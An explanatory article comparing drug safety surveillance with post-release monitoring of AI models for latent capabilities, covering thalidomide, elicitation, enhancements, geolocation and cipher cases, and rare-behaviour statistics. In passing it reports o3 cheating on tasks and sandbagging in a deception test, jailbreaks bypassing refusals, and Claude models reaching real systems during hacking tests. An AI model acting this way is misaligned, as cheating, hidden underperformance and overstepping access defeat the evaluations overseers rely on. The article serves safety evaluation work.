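# Detecting Latent Capabilities of AI Models After Release

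## How medicines are watched after approval, and why AI is compared with them

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of harms from medicines, chiefly once they are in use. A drug company tests a new medicine on volunteers before a regulator approves it, but some harms are discovered only after far more people have taken it. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of suspected harm for as long as the medicine is on sale. Artificial intelligence (AI) has a similar gap between testing and use. After testing and releasing a model, a developer can learn from users that it has a latent capability, meaning an ability that nobody at the company had established. The ability may be useful or trivial, or it may be one the developer would have wanted to know about before release, such as breaking into computer systems.

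Since at least 2021, doctors, computer scientists and policy researchers have argued that the methods of pharmacovigilance, the surveillance of drugs after approval, could help with AI. How far they are right depends on what that surveillance does and on the assumptions about drugs that it relies on.

### Thalidomide and the first reporting schemes

Doctors were reporting drug deaths long before any government asked them to. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) starts in January 1848, when a girl named Hannah Greener died after a doctor gave her chloroform as an anaesthetic for removing an infected toenail. More deaths followed, and the medical journal *The Lancet* set up a commission that urged doctors in Britain and its colonies to report deaths under anaesthesia. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed 107 people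 in the United States. In response, Congress passed a law the next year requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but the law did little about harms that appear after the sale.

Thalidomide changed that. The drug went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness, and it soon reached more than 50 countries, according to the review *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*. By 1959 babies in Germany were being born with phocomelia, a rare malformation of the limbs. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety data insufficient and withheld approval. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations, ordinarily seen in about 1.5% of babies, occurred in up to 20% of those whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy.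 At about the same time a German doctor, Widukind Lenz, raised the same suspicion at a paediatric convention. The companies withdrew the drug. It had harmed an estimated 12,000 infants, of whom about 40% died.

Governments then began to collect doctors' suspicions systematically. In 1962 the US Congress required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) recount in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. In 1963 the World Health Organization's governing assembly called for a systematic collection of reports of adverse drug reactions, and in 1964 Britain introduced the Yellow Card, a standard form for reporting a suspected reaction. WHO's *Networks* page traces the Programme for International Drug Monitoring, founded in 1968, to the assembly's resolution. The programme began with ten countries and now has more than 170 member countries and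 territories. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* explains that members pool their reports because a pattern of harm may be too faint to see in one country's data. Their shared database, *VigiBase*, held over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to its resource profile.

### Why trials leave harms undiscovered

Trial size is the easiest limit to quantify. Studies during a drug's development generally enrol no more than 3,000 people, according to Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient out of 10,000. The chance that a trial of 3,000 people contains no case at all is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. If a million patients later take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer the reaction. Even if a case does occur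 in the trial, researchers may learn little from it, since one person among 3,000 could have fallen sick anyway.

Trials are also short, so they cannot show a harm that takes years to develop. Researchers often exclude the very young, the very old, people with several illnesses and people who take other medicines, though all of these groups may be given the drug later. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) also names ethical considerations as a limit of trials.

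Testing before sale missed thalidomide's harm to unborn babies much more because of who was studied than because of how many. At the rate McBride observed, a hundred exposed pregnancies would have produced about 20 malformed babies, compared with the usual one or two, so even a small study of such pregnancies could have caught the problem. Nobody had run a suitable one before the drug went on sale, and a trial ten times larger in people who were not pregnant would not have revealed the malformations.

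### From report to warning

Pharmacovigilance is a cycle. *From Theory to Practice* (2025), a paper on uses of language models that includes drug safety as a case, lists the phases as collecting and analysing reports, assessing them, deciding and acting, communicating, and monitoring the result. The response to thalidomide took so long partly because it went through most of these phases before any institution existed to run them.

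The cycle starts with a spontaneous report, an unsolicited report of a suspected effect from a user, a professional or a company. McBride's letter was effectively one. Fornasier and colleagues point out that it already contained the elements such a report needs.

A report, or more often a group of them, may amount to a signal, meaning information that suggests a new link between a product and an effect strongly enough to justify investigation, but does not yet prove it. The jump from 1.5% to 20% was a signal, but it was one doctor's observation of the women in his care, and chance or some other shared exposure might have explained it. Lenz's suspicion, formed independently on another continent, made those explanations much less likely. Modern reviewers also use statistics to compare the number of reports linking a drug to a reaction with the number expected if there were no link.

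The next step is to assess whether the drug caused the effect. Doctors can sometimes stop the drug and see whether the reaction goes away (a dechallenge), or give it again and see whether the reaction returns (a rechallenge). They also check what else the patient was taking. They then grade the link as certain, probable, possible or unlikely, with two further grades for reports they cannot judge. Neither test could show whether thalidomide caused birth defects, because stopping the drug does not undo a birth defect and giving it to more pregnant women as a test would have been unethical. The evidence had to come from studying pregnancies in which women had already taken it.

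The regulator or the company then acts, for example by changing the drug's label or, in extreme cases such as thalidomide, withdrawing the drug. Recalls, which include corrections to a product as well as removals, affect an average of more than 1,300 drugs a year, according to Balendran and colleagues. European regulators require a summary for doctors that sorts known reactions by frequency, from "very common" (at least one patient in ten) to "very rare" (fewer than one in 10,000), and a plainer leaflet for patients. Companies continue to send periodic safety reports, and new reports restart the process.

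With thalidomide, two years passed between the first German cases and McBride's letter. During that time, doctors in separate clinics had much of the information, but no office was responsible for putting it together.

### The AI side

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training process has adjusted using large amounts of data. The most relevant models here are general-purpose ones, also known as foundation models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes these as capable of a range of general tasks, such as producing text, altering images and generating audio. It gives the example of GPT-4, which the company OpenAI used to build the chatbot ChatGPT. Developers release new versions of a model, and the versions can differ in what they can do.

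A user directs a model with a prompt, usually a written request. A session is a continuous series of prompts and answers. Many models can also use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, which often let them do things they cannot do alone. In pre-release evaluation, the developer or outside experts test the model, using methods that include fixed sets of questions and deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour. Deployment is when the model goes into use, through an app, inside other companies' products, or as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

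Developers keep learning about their own models after deployment. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) names GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek as systems whose capabilities have surprised even their developers after release.

The parts of the two systems can be lined up as follows.

| In medicine | In AI | How well the match holds |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, down to the batch | Model, down to the version | Well, though a developer can change a model far more easily than a company can change a drug |
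| Patient | User session | One of the two weakest: many users are looking for the effect |
| Adverse reaction | Newly observed capability | One of the two weakest: a capability is not itself a harm |
| Dose, and number of people treated | Amount of use | Partly: some sessions involve far more effort than others |
| Other drugs taken at the same time | Prompt, tools and surrounding software | Partly: a drug can act alone, but a model needs a prompt |
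| Clinical trial | Pre-release evaluation | Well: both cover limited numbers and limited conditions |
| Stopping a drug and giving it again | Repeating a task with one element changed | Better than in medicine: a repeat can usually be run without endangering anyone |

European law defines an adverse reaction as a response to a medicine that is "noxious and unintended", but a new AI capability need not be either. If a model turns out to be good at finding flaws in software, a company can use it to repair its own programs, and a thief can use it to break into someone else's. A report of the capability therefore doesn't establish whether anyone has been harmed or will be, and someone has to judge separately who could use it, for what, and how much harm that would do. However, an investigator may learn of a capability before anyone has misused it, whereas a drug reaction has already hurt a patient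 by the time it is discovered.

The difference between patients and users seems at least as serious a problem. Patients don't usually try to bring on a drug's side effects, but some users spend weeks trying to find out what a model can do, for research, for fun or to commit crimes. They use elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or extra computation that gets a model to show its abilities. Simple rates of reports per session can therefore mislead. A million sessions of homework help may reveal nothing about a hacking ability that one determined security team may find in an afternoon, and a burst of reports may mean only that somebody has published a clever technique. Medicine has a partial parallel in people who take prescription drugs for their intoxicating effects. Since 2012 the European definition of an adverse reaction has covered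 misuse and abuse as well as ordinary treatment.

### From hospital algorithms to general-purpose models

The comparison seems to have begun with Peter Embí, an American physician who studies medical computing. In Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement?*, he recalls saying at a meeting in Portland, Oregon, that hospitals would need "something akin to pharmacovigilance" for the algorithms they were adopting. He called it algorithmovigilance, and Balendran and colleagues credit him with proposing the term in 2021. In *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance*, Embí (2024) defines it as the evaluation, monitoring, understanding and prevention of adverse effects of algorithms in health care, which is the definition of pharmacovigilance with algorithms in place of medicines.

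Balendran and colleagues worked the idea out in more detail than earlier work had. They took five practices from drug safety and asked what each would involve for medical AI. Evaluation after approval would mean testing a system on data from other hospitals and later years. Patients and staff, as well as developers, could file case reports, and each report would record the software version and the events leading up to the error. Shared vocabularies would let hospitals compare reports. To find the cause of an error, investigators would reproduce it, then remove or replace parts of the system until they found the one responsible. Each system would also come with a table of its known adverse events, like the one doctors get with a drug.

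They also list differences between AI systems and drugs. An AI system's performance depends much more than a drug's on its surroundings, including the hospital's other software and working habits. Developers can also update it easily. Investigators may need identifiable patient records, whereas drug safety studies can often use anonymous ones.

An "adverse AI-system reaction" is nearly always an error, such as a misread scan. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) similarly recommends monitoring after release to catch "behavioral drift", a gradual change in how a system behaves. Discovering a latent capability is different, because the model has succeeded at something. A hospital can notice an error by comparing the output with the right answer, but it has no such comparison for an ability that nobody thought to look for. *Large language models require a new form of oversight*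 (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem by proposing that monitoring of language models be organised around capabilities.

Some proposals for general-purpose AI are older than the paper by Balendran and colleagues. The archive of the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, NAIAC (2025), lists a November 2023 recommendation to improve the monitoring of emerging AI risks through adverse event reporting. A month later, the Ada Lovelace Institute published its study of FDA oversight, based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. The study looked mainly at medical devices and concluded that foundation models were at least as complex as the riskiest class of device and more novel. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed a reporting system for AI incidents and noted that the phrase "adverse event reporting" is used most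 often in medicine.

The AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation?* calls an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor" and suggests asking which FDA practices would suit which stage of AI development. The Ada Lovelace Institute worries that an approval process modeled on the FDA's could overlook unexpected capabilities, because the FDA judges a device for a narrow, stated purpose and a general-purpose model has no such purpose.

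That objection applies more strongly to approval than to reporting. As Gailmard and colleagues observe, the FDA's database of adverse events lets the agency watch for risks without naming them in advance. A doctor could report phocomelia in 1961 without anyone having predicted it in 1956. Reporting of this kind is probably the most useful thing medicine can offer for a model whose abilities no one can list beforehand.

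## What counts as a latent capability

A capability is latent if the released model has it and the developer had not established this by the time of release. "Established" means that the developer ran a test and got a result, so suspicion alone is not enough. A user's surprise doesn't prove either condition, since abilities that a company measured a year earlier often surprise the public.

Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal tests, so they have to infer what it knew about a model from what it publishes. The main source is the system card, a report on how the developer tested the model and what it found. Staff may know of a capability that the card leaves out, so calling a capability latent usually means that it was missing from the public record.

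### Four ways to miss an ability

An *unelicited ability* is one that nobody has drawn out of the model, although the right request would have produced it on the day of release.

An *enhancement-dependent ability* appears only with a post-release enhancement, which is a technique or tool that someone adds after release and that makes the model more capable without retraining it from scratch. For example, a model that fails at long multiplication may succeed once someone connects it to a calculator. Better prompts before release would not have revealed this ability, and the tool may not have existed then.

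A *rare behaviour* occurs on ordinary requests, but so seldom that only heavy use reveals it. OpenAI (2025) reported in its system card for the models o3 and o4-mini that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, caught o3 trying to cheat on roughly 1% of task attempts. In a few hundred attempts, testers can catch a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, but they would almost certainly miss one that occurs once in ten million.

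An *unnoticed use* is a harmful application of an ability that the developer already knew about. Suppose a company has measured how well its model writes Hungarian, then learns from the first fraud report that criminals are using it to imitate a Hungarian bank. This fits the definition of a latent capability only if "writes convincing letters from a bank" counts as a different capability from "writes good Hungarian".

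### Four things that look similar

Companies change models that are already on sale, sometimes without telling anyone. OpenAI notes in the o3 system card that its comparison figures for live models such as o1 come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the figures at launch. If a user finds an ability in June that nobody saw in March, the developer may have altered the model in May. Repeating the request on the March version would show whether the update added the ability, provided the company has kept that version. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model's original parameters can run this check. If the update added the ability, it was not latent in the March version, though it may still be latent in the May version, which is also a released model.

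A failed safeguard can look like the discovery of a latent capability. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the refusal. When OpenAI tested o3 on questions about creating biological threats, it also tested a "helpful-only" copy, trained to answer even unsafe requests. The copy scored above 20% on each of the five stages of the process, while the versions intended for launch refused every operational planning step. A user who later jailbroke o3 into answering would have shown OpenAI a flaw in its safeguards but taught it little about the model's knowledge. However, if a developer tests only the refusing version, it doesn't know what the model could do without the refusals, so a jailbreak may also reveal a latent capability.

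A model may also hide an ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. METR saw nothing in o3's outputs that suggested deliberate sandbagging, but it warned that outputs alone might not show it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did observe o3 sandbagging in a test for that behaviour, even when its instructions gave it no goal. An ability hidden this way still meets the definition, since the developer has not established it. However, more attempts and better prompts, which usually raise the score of a model that testers have under-elicited, may not raise the score of one that is sandbagging.

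Capabilities added by further training are the hardest of the lookalikes to distinguish from latent ones. If an open-weight model can do something new after someone trains it on new material, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had or added a new one.

### Elicitation and creation

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) base the distinction on a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce with finite sampling, search and other computation. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours within this set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set. Li and Liu think the training method does not determine which of these occurs. They reject the common view that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, only brings out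 what the model already has, while reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, creates new abilities.

The word "practically" is needed because a language model gives a tiny probability to a vast number of possible texts. If any probability above zero counted, almost every model would already have almost every ability.

The mathematics shows how much elicitation can achieve by itself. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good answers and penalises the model for straying from its original behaviour. The ideal result of that training is

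q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where p₀(y|x) is the original probability of giving answer y to request x, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the old probabilities, and no multiplication can lift a probability of zero.

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly once in 1,000 tries. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so they go from 999 to 1 against to about 22 to 1 in favour. The trained model succeeds about 96% of the time. It looks as if it has learned something new, but a tester who drew a few thousand answers from the original model would probably have seen a right one. If the starting probability had been one in a trillion, the same training would have raised it only to about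 one in 45 million, and nobody would have noticed the change.

Li and Liu describe a model's possible behaviours as a landscape. Behaviours in "basins" appear under ordinary use, and those in "tails" appear when someone samples many answers. Others sit behind "barriers", which the model can only get past through a series of unlikely intermediate steps, as in a long plan that uses several tools. Sampling more answers doesn't reliably produce these behaviours, but search, feedback on partial progress or outside tools may. The model cannot reach the remaining behaviours without new information or a different training process.

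Reinforcement learning has produced strategies that no human demonstrated. Li and Liu accept that it can help to create abilities, but they attribute this to the search, tools and outside feedback that accompany the reward. By the same reasoning, supervised fine-tuning can create an ability if the example answers come from a stronger model. An investigator therefore needs to know where the training material came from, as well as which method the trainer used.

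Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments. They concede that there is no single way to measure accessible support and that its boundary depends on the budget. A tester who can make a million attempts will count some behaviors as elicited that a tester limited to a hundred would count as created.

Li and Liu write about how developers train a base model, but their criterion also applies if the released model takes the base model's place. Someone who fine-tunes a released model on 50 short examples and gets fluent legal drafting has probably elicited a latent ability that the developer could have found. Training the model on thousands of unpublished laboratory procedures probably creates a new ability, which was not latent and which no testing before release would have revealed.

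Li and Liu's criterion treats tools differently from the definition of a latent capability. They list tool use among the things that can expand what a model can do, so they would class some enhancement-dependent abilities as created. For surveillance, it seems better to count these abilities as latent, because the developer released the same parameters and could attach the same tool and run the same test. This approach also has a limit. A chatbot connected to a chess program will play superb chess, but the skill belongs to the chess program, so it is more useful to ask what the chatbot adds.

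### How much an enhancement can add

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to measure very different enhancements in one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They recorded the score of an enhanced model trained with an amount of computation C, then estimated C′, the training computation a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The gain is C′/C. If giving a model a web browser improves its answers as much as five times the training computation would, the gain is 5.

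Most of the enhancements they surveyed came out above 5, and some above 20.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of many candidate programs (AlphaCode) | About 6 on a coding test | About 0.45% | Less than double |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
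| Teaching the model to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Teaching it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Generating 100 answers and having a verifier pick the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Many entries are lower bounds because Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much computation, so Toolformer's gain had to be more than 20. Davidson and colleagues place little confidence in any single figure. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with five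 times the computation, since a tool such as a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic.

The costs matter as much as the gains. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. One per cent of that is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, which a small company or a determined hobbyist could afford. They therefore suggest a "safety buffer", meaning that a developer should introduce protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, because someone else may improve it to that level.

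These figures are out of date, because the survey covered models such as GPT-3 and developers have since built several of the techniques into their products. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length before answering, and to browse the web, run code and edit images while reasoning. Telling such a model to think step by step presumably helps much less than it did in 2023.

The newer measurements in the o3 card vary. Web browsing raised o3's score by 7% on questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, but it didn't help o4-mini. In a simulated attack on an online shop's network, neither model succeeded alone or with a rough plan, but both did fairly well once OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code. These are changes in test scores, and converting them into compute-equivalent gains would require comparable models trained with different amounts of computation. The scores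 alone don't show whether the typical gain has risen or fallen since 2023. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, since other prompts, further fine-tuning, longer runs or different surrounding software could reveal more capability.

### Locating photographs with o3

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. A day later, a user posted that o3 had worked out the location of a picture with "not even a tree in sight". TechSpot, which reproduced the post, described people uploading restaurant menus and selfies and telling the model to imagine it was playing GeoGuessr, an online game where players guess the location of Google Street View images. People worried that a stranger could use the same trick to find out where somebody lives.

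Within about a day, the public found that the model could work out where photos were taken, but OpenAI had already tested an earlier model for this ability, so it is not the perfect example of an unelicited ability that it seems to be. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), published almost 19 months earlier for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, covers tests of photo location on public image datasets, including one of GeoGuessr images. OpenAI also recognized that the ability could expose people who do not want others to know where they are, but thought the risk was limited because the model generally identified nothing more precise than the city.

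The o3 card includes tests of whether the models identify people in photographs, but none for places. OpenAI's launch announcement described the new image reasoning without explicitly mentioning location, according to heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*.

The press tests suggest that o3 was better than its predecessors, but by less than the excitement implied. TechSpot reports a comparison by TechCrunch in which GPT-4o, an older model without image reasoning, usually gave the same answer as o3, and did so faster. The exception was a photograph of a purple rhino head in a bar, which o3 correctly placed in a Williamsburg speakeasy, while GPT-4o guessed a British pub. When heise online tried o4-mini, the model recognised a striking mountain lake at once but spent a minute and a half on an ordinary German residential street and got it wrong.

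o3 and o4-mini looked more capable at locating photographs in a match against a stronger player and in a larger set of tests. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes a five-round match in which o3 narrowly outscored an expert, although its guess was closer in only two rounds. The expert also planted false coordinates in the image files, and o3 rejected them because they pointed to Bangkok and the scenery looked Andean. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes 500 tests by the investigative group Bellingcat, in which a version of o4-mini clearly performed best. Google Lens, an image search tool, beat most of the other models, so anyone who wanted to locate a stranger's photograph already had a decent alternative.

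Some of the early successes may also have depended little on the pictures. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, had to switch off ChatGPT's memory because the model otherwise used hints from earlier conversations.

Naming the city was not a latent capability in April 2025, and the threat to privacy was not an unnoticed use, because OpenAI had documented both in 2023. Naming the exact bar is more plausibly latent. It would be an unelicited ability rather than an enhancement-dependent one, since o3 launched with zooming and web search. But the definition assumes that a model either has a capability or lacks it, and the ability to locate photographs comes in degrees. "Can locate photographs" is therefore too vague to classify as established or unestablished. A more specific claim, such as "names the right street for half of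 ordinary residential photographs, using web search", can be tested, and the 2023 result does not cover it.

### Breaking historical ciphers

On 30 September 2026 Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had read a coded 1809 letter to Marshal Marmont, one of Napoleon's commanders. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Church supplied one prompt and one image, and the model took six hours. The image was a blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal. The model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, which different specialists normally do, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026).

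Dozens of other solutions appeared that autumn, some from Anthropic's models. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period, according to the same AFP story, published in The Straits Times as *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

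Church argues that a wrong key would almost certainly not turn two dozen lines of symbols into coherent, historically accurate text. A false solution is more likely to fit a shorter message. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model tackled a puzzle of just 64 numbers attributed to the seventeenth-century writer Thomas Urquhart. After Schneier (2026) passed on the news in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, readers linked to an attempted refutation and questioned whether the puzzle was in the original book.

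Earlier models had already shown part of the ability. In February 2026, Tomokiyo described on the blog Cryptiana (2026) a cipher from a Japanese television series that an AI system failed to solve. The solver factors a 36-digit number into primes and reads the exponents 5, 14, 9, 7, 13 and 1 as letters, which spell ENIGMA. By June, *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* (Antal, Pavuk and colleagues, 2026) had reported that GPT-5.2 could do most of the work of transcribing and deciphering old postcards, typically written in simple substitution ciphers. Researchers had also tested five leading models on modern cryptography. The abstract Schneier quotes in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* reports success rates of 65% to 86% on schemes with known practical weaknesses.

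Church's result most likely reflects an unelicited ability, because one request was enough and nobody had to build a new tool. Whether the ability was latent depends on what OpenAI had tested, which can't be determined from The Straits Times' account. The ability may also predate GPT-6. Giving GPT-5.2 the same scan and the same six hours would help show whether the older model already had it and users had overlooked it.

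Even a full list of OpenAI's tests might not settle whether this capability was latent. Suppose the company had tested codebreaking and the reading of poor scans separately, but never together on a Napoleonic letter. If every untested combination counts as a latent capability, every model has endlessly many and the term is useless for surveillance. But if we treat a test of "codebreaking" as covering every cipher ever written, hardly anything will count as latent.

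A workable compromise is to count an ability as separate if knowing about it would have changed someone's decision. The step from naming a city to naming a building clearly meets this test, because OpenAI's reassurance in 2023 depended on the difference. The ciphers matter to historians, but knowing about that ability probably wouldn't have changed what OpenAI did before release, unless it had taken six hours of unaided codebreaking as a warning that the model might be as persistent on harmful tasks.

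## Why testing before release misses some capabilities

The case for watching models after release depends on four claims about the testing that comes before it:

1. Developers test a model on far fewer requests than users will send it, so a behaviour can be absent from the tests and still occur often in use.
2. Testers count only the behaviours they have thought of, on requests that may not resemble what users will ask.
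3. Testers have limited time and money, so a model's failure in a test doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.
4. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

The claim about numbers is the easiest to establish, because most of it is arithmetic that drug researchers already use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability p on each request, and n independent requests produce no case of it. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

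(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for an event's rate is about 3/n after n trials without the event. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 1 in 20. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it when n is above 30. For smaller samples, the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for early medical trials.

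A trial of 3,000 patients with no case of a reaction cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a drug tested on 6,000 patients for six months each, or 3,000 person-years, without a case of liver failure. If one person in 100,000 ordinarily suffers liver failure each year, the trial cannot rule out a rate almost 100 times as high among patients on the drug.

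If an AI model shows no sign of a capability in 10,000 test prompts, the capability could plausibly still appear in up to 3 in 10,000 prompts. Deployed language models answer billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). At one billion prompts a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300,000 occurrences daily. To lower the limit to one occurrence a day, the developer would need three billion test prompts in which the capability never appeared, as many as users send in three days.

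300,000 is an upper limit, not a prediction. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how far apart the two can be. Radiologists give patients a contrast agent to make scans clearer, and an old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of them. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate, though few doctors would expect the new agent to be that dangerous. When Winkler and colleagues combined the data with a prior expectation that the two agents were about equally risky, the 95% limit fell to 0.11%, and the average estimate was 0.022%.

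AI developers can draw conclusions about a new model from a previous model's record, but that record is least useful for abilities the new model has gained.

### What the rule assumes

The 3/n limit holds only if the test prompts are independent random draws from the requests that users will send, and they rarely are. A tester who writes 100 tasks and rewords each one 100 times has 10,000 prompts. But if the model's success depends mainly on the task, the results contain about as much information as 100 prompts, and the limit is closer to 3% than to 0.03%. The tester also has to guess what people will ask. For example, a sample of traffic from before it became popular to use o3 to work out where photographs were taken would probably have included few such requests.

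The mismatch can also make a test result more reassuring than the rule implies. Testers who use hostile prompts may provoke a behaviour more often than ordinary users would, so if the testers never see it, that is stronger evidence that it is rare in ordinary use.

The bigger problem for latent capabilities is that testers have to decide what to look for before they can count how often it occurs. Drug trials have less of this problem, because a patient who falls ill will usually tell a doctor, whatever the illness is. A program that marks a mathematics test records only right and wrong answers, not whether the model could also read Napoleonic ciphers. The number of cipher trials is zero rather than 10,000, so every value of p fits the result equally well.

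Testers can even miss an event that happens during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth case, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed, and the company did not identify it until at least August.

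The rule of three is therefore most useful for rare behaviours that someone has already defined. It does not cover abilities that nobody has tried to draw out, or that depend on tools nobody has built yet.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Jones and colleagues tried to get more information out of a small test. An ordinary test records only whether an answer showed the behaviour, so they measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that any one response to it shows the behaviour. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 0.0001. Sending every query thousands of times would take a lot of compute, so they mostly calculated the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model.

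Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Statisticians call the cut-off for such a small top share an extreme quantile. In a test of 100 queries, a developer can measure the highest elicitation probability, which is roughly the value that one query in 100 exceeds. If users send a million requests after release, the highest probability will be roughly the value that one query in a million exceeds, which the developer has to forecast.

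To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that the largest values from many different distributions settle into one of three patterns. The "Gumbel-tail" method assumes that the scores follow the one named after Gumbel. If ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds, then for large n

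ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where a and b are constants. This is a straight line, so the researchers fit it to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to a larger n and convert the result back into a probability.

If the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000, then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under a straight-line extrapolation, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by another third, to 6.1 and then 4.1. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

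The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the researchers used small samples of these queries to forecast the worst query in much larger samples. They compared the method with a simpler baseline that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of concentrating on the extremes.

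Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the worst-query experiment, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten across all combinations of sample sizes and models. The forecasting method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, which matters because an underestimate gives a developer false reassurance.

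| What they forecast for misuse | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | About 50 | About 250 |
| Share of queries that produce the behaviour routinely | About 6 to 7 | About 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence across all queries | About 20 | About 320 |

Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, so an average error of a factor of 50 implies that the rest missed by factors in the thousands. Those misses probably involved very small probabilities, such as mistaking one in a billion for one in a trillion, since the average absolute errors were below 0.02.

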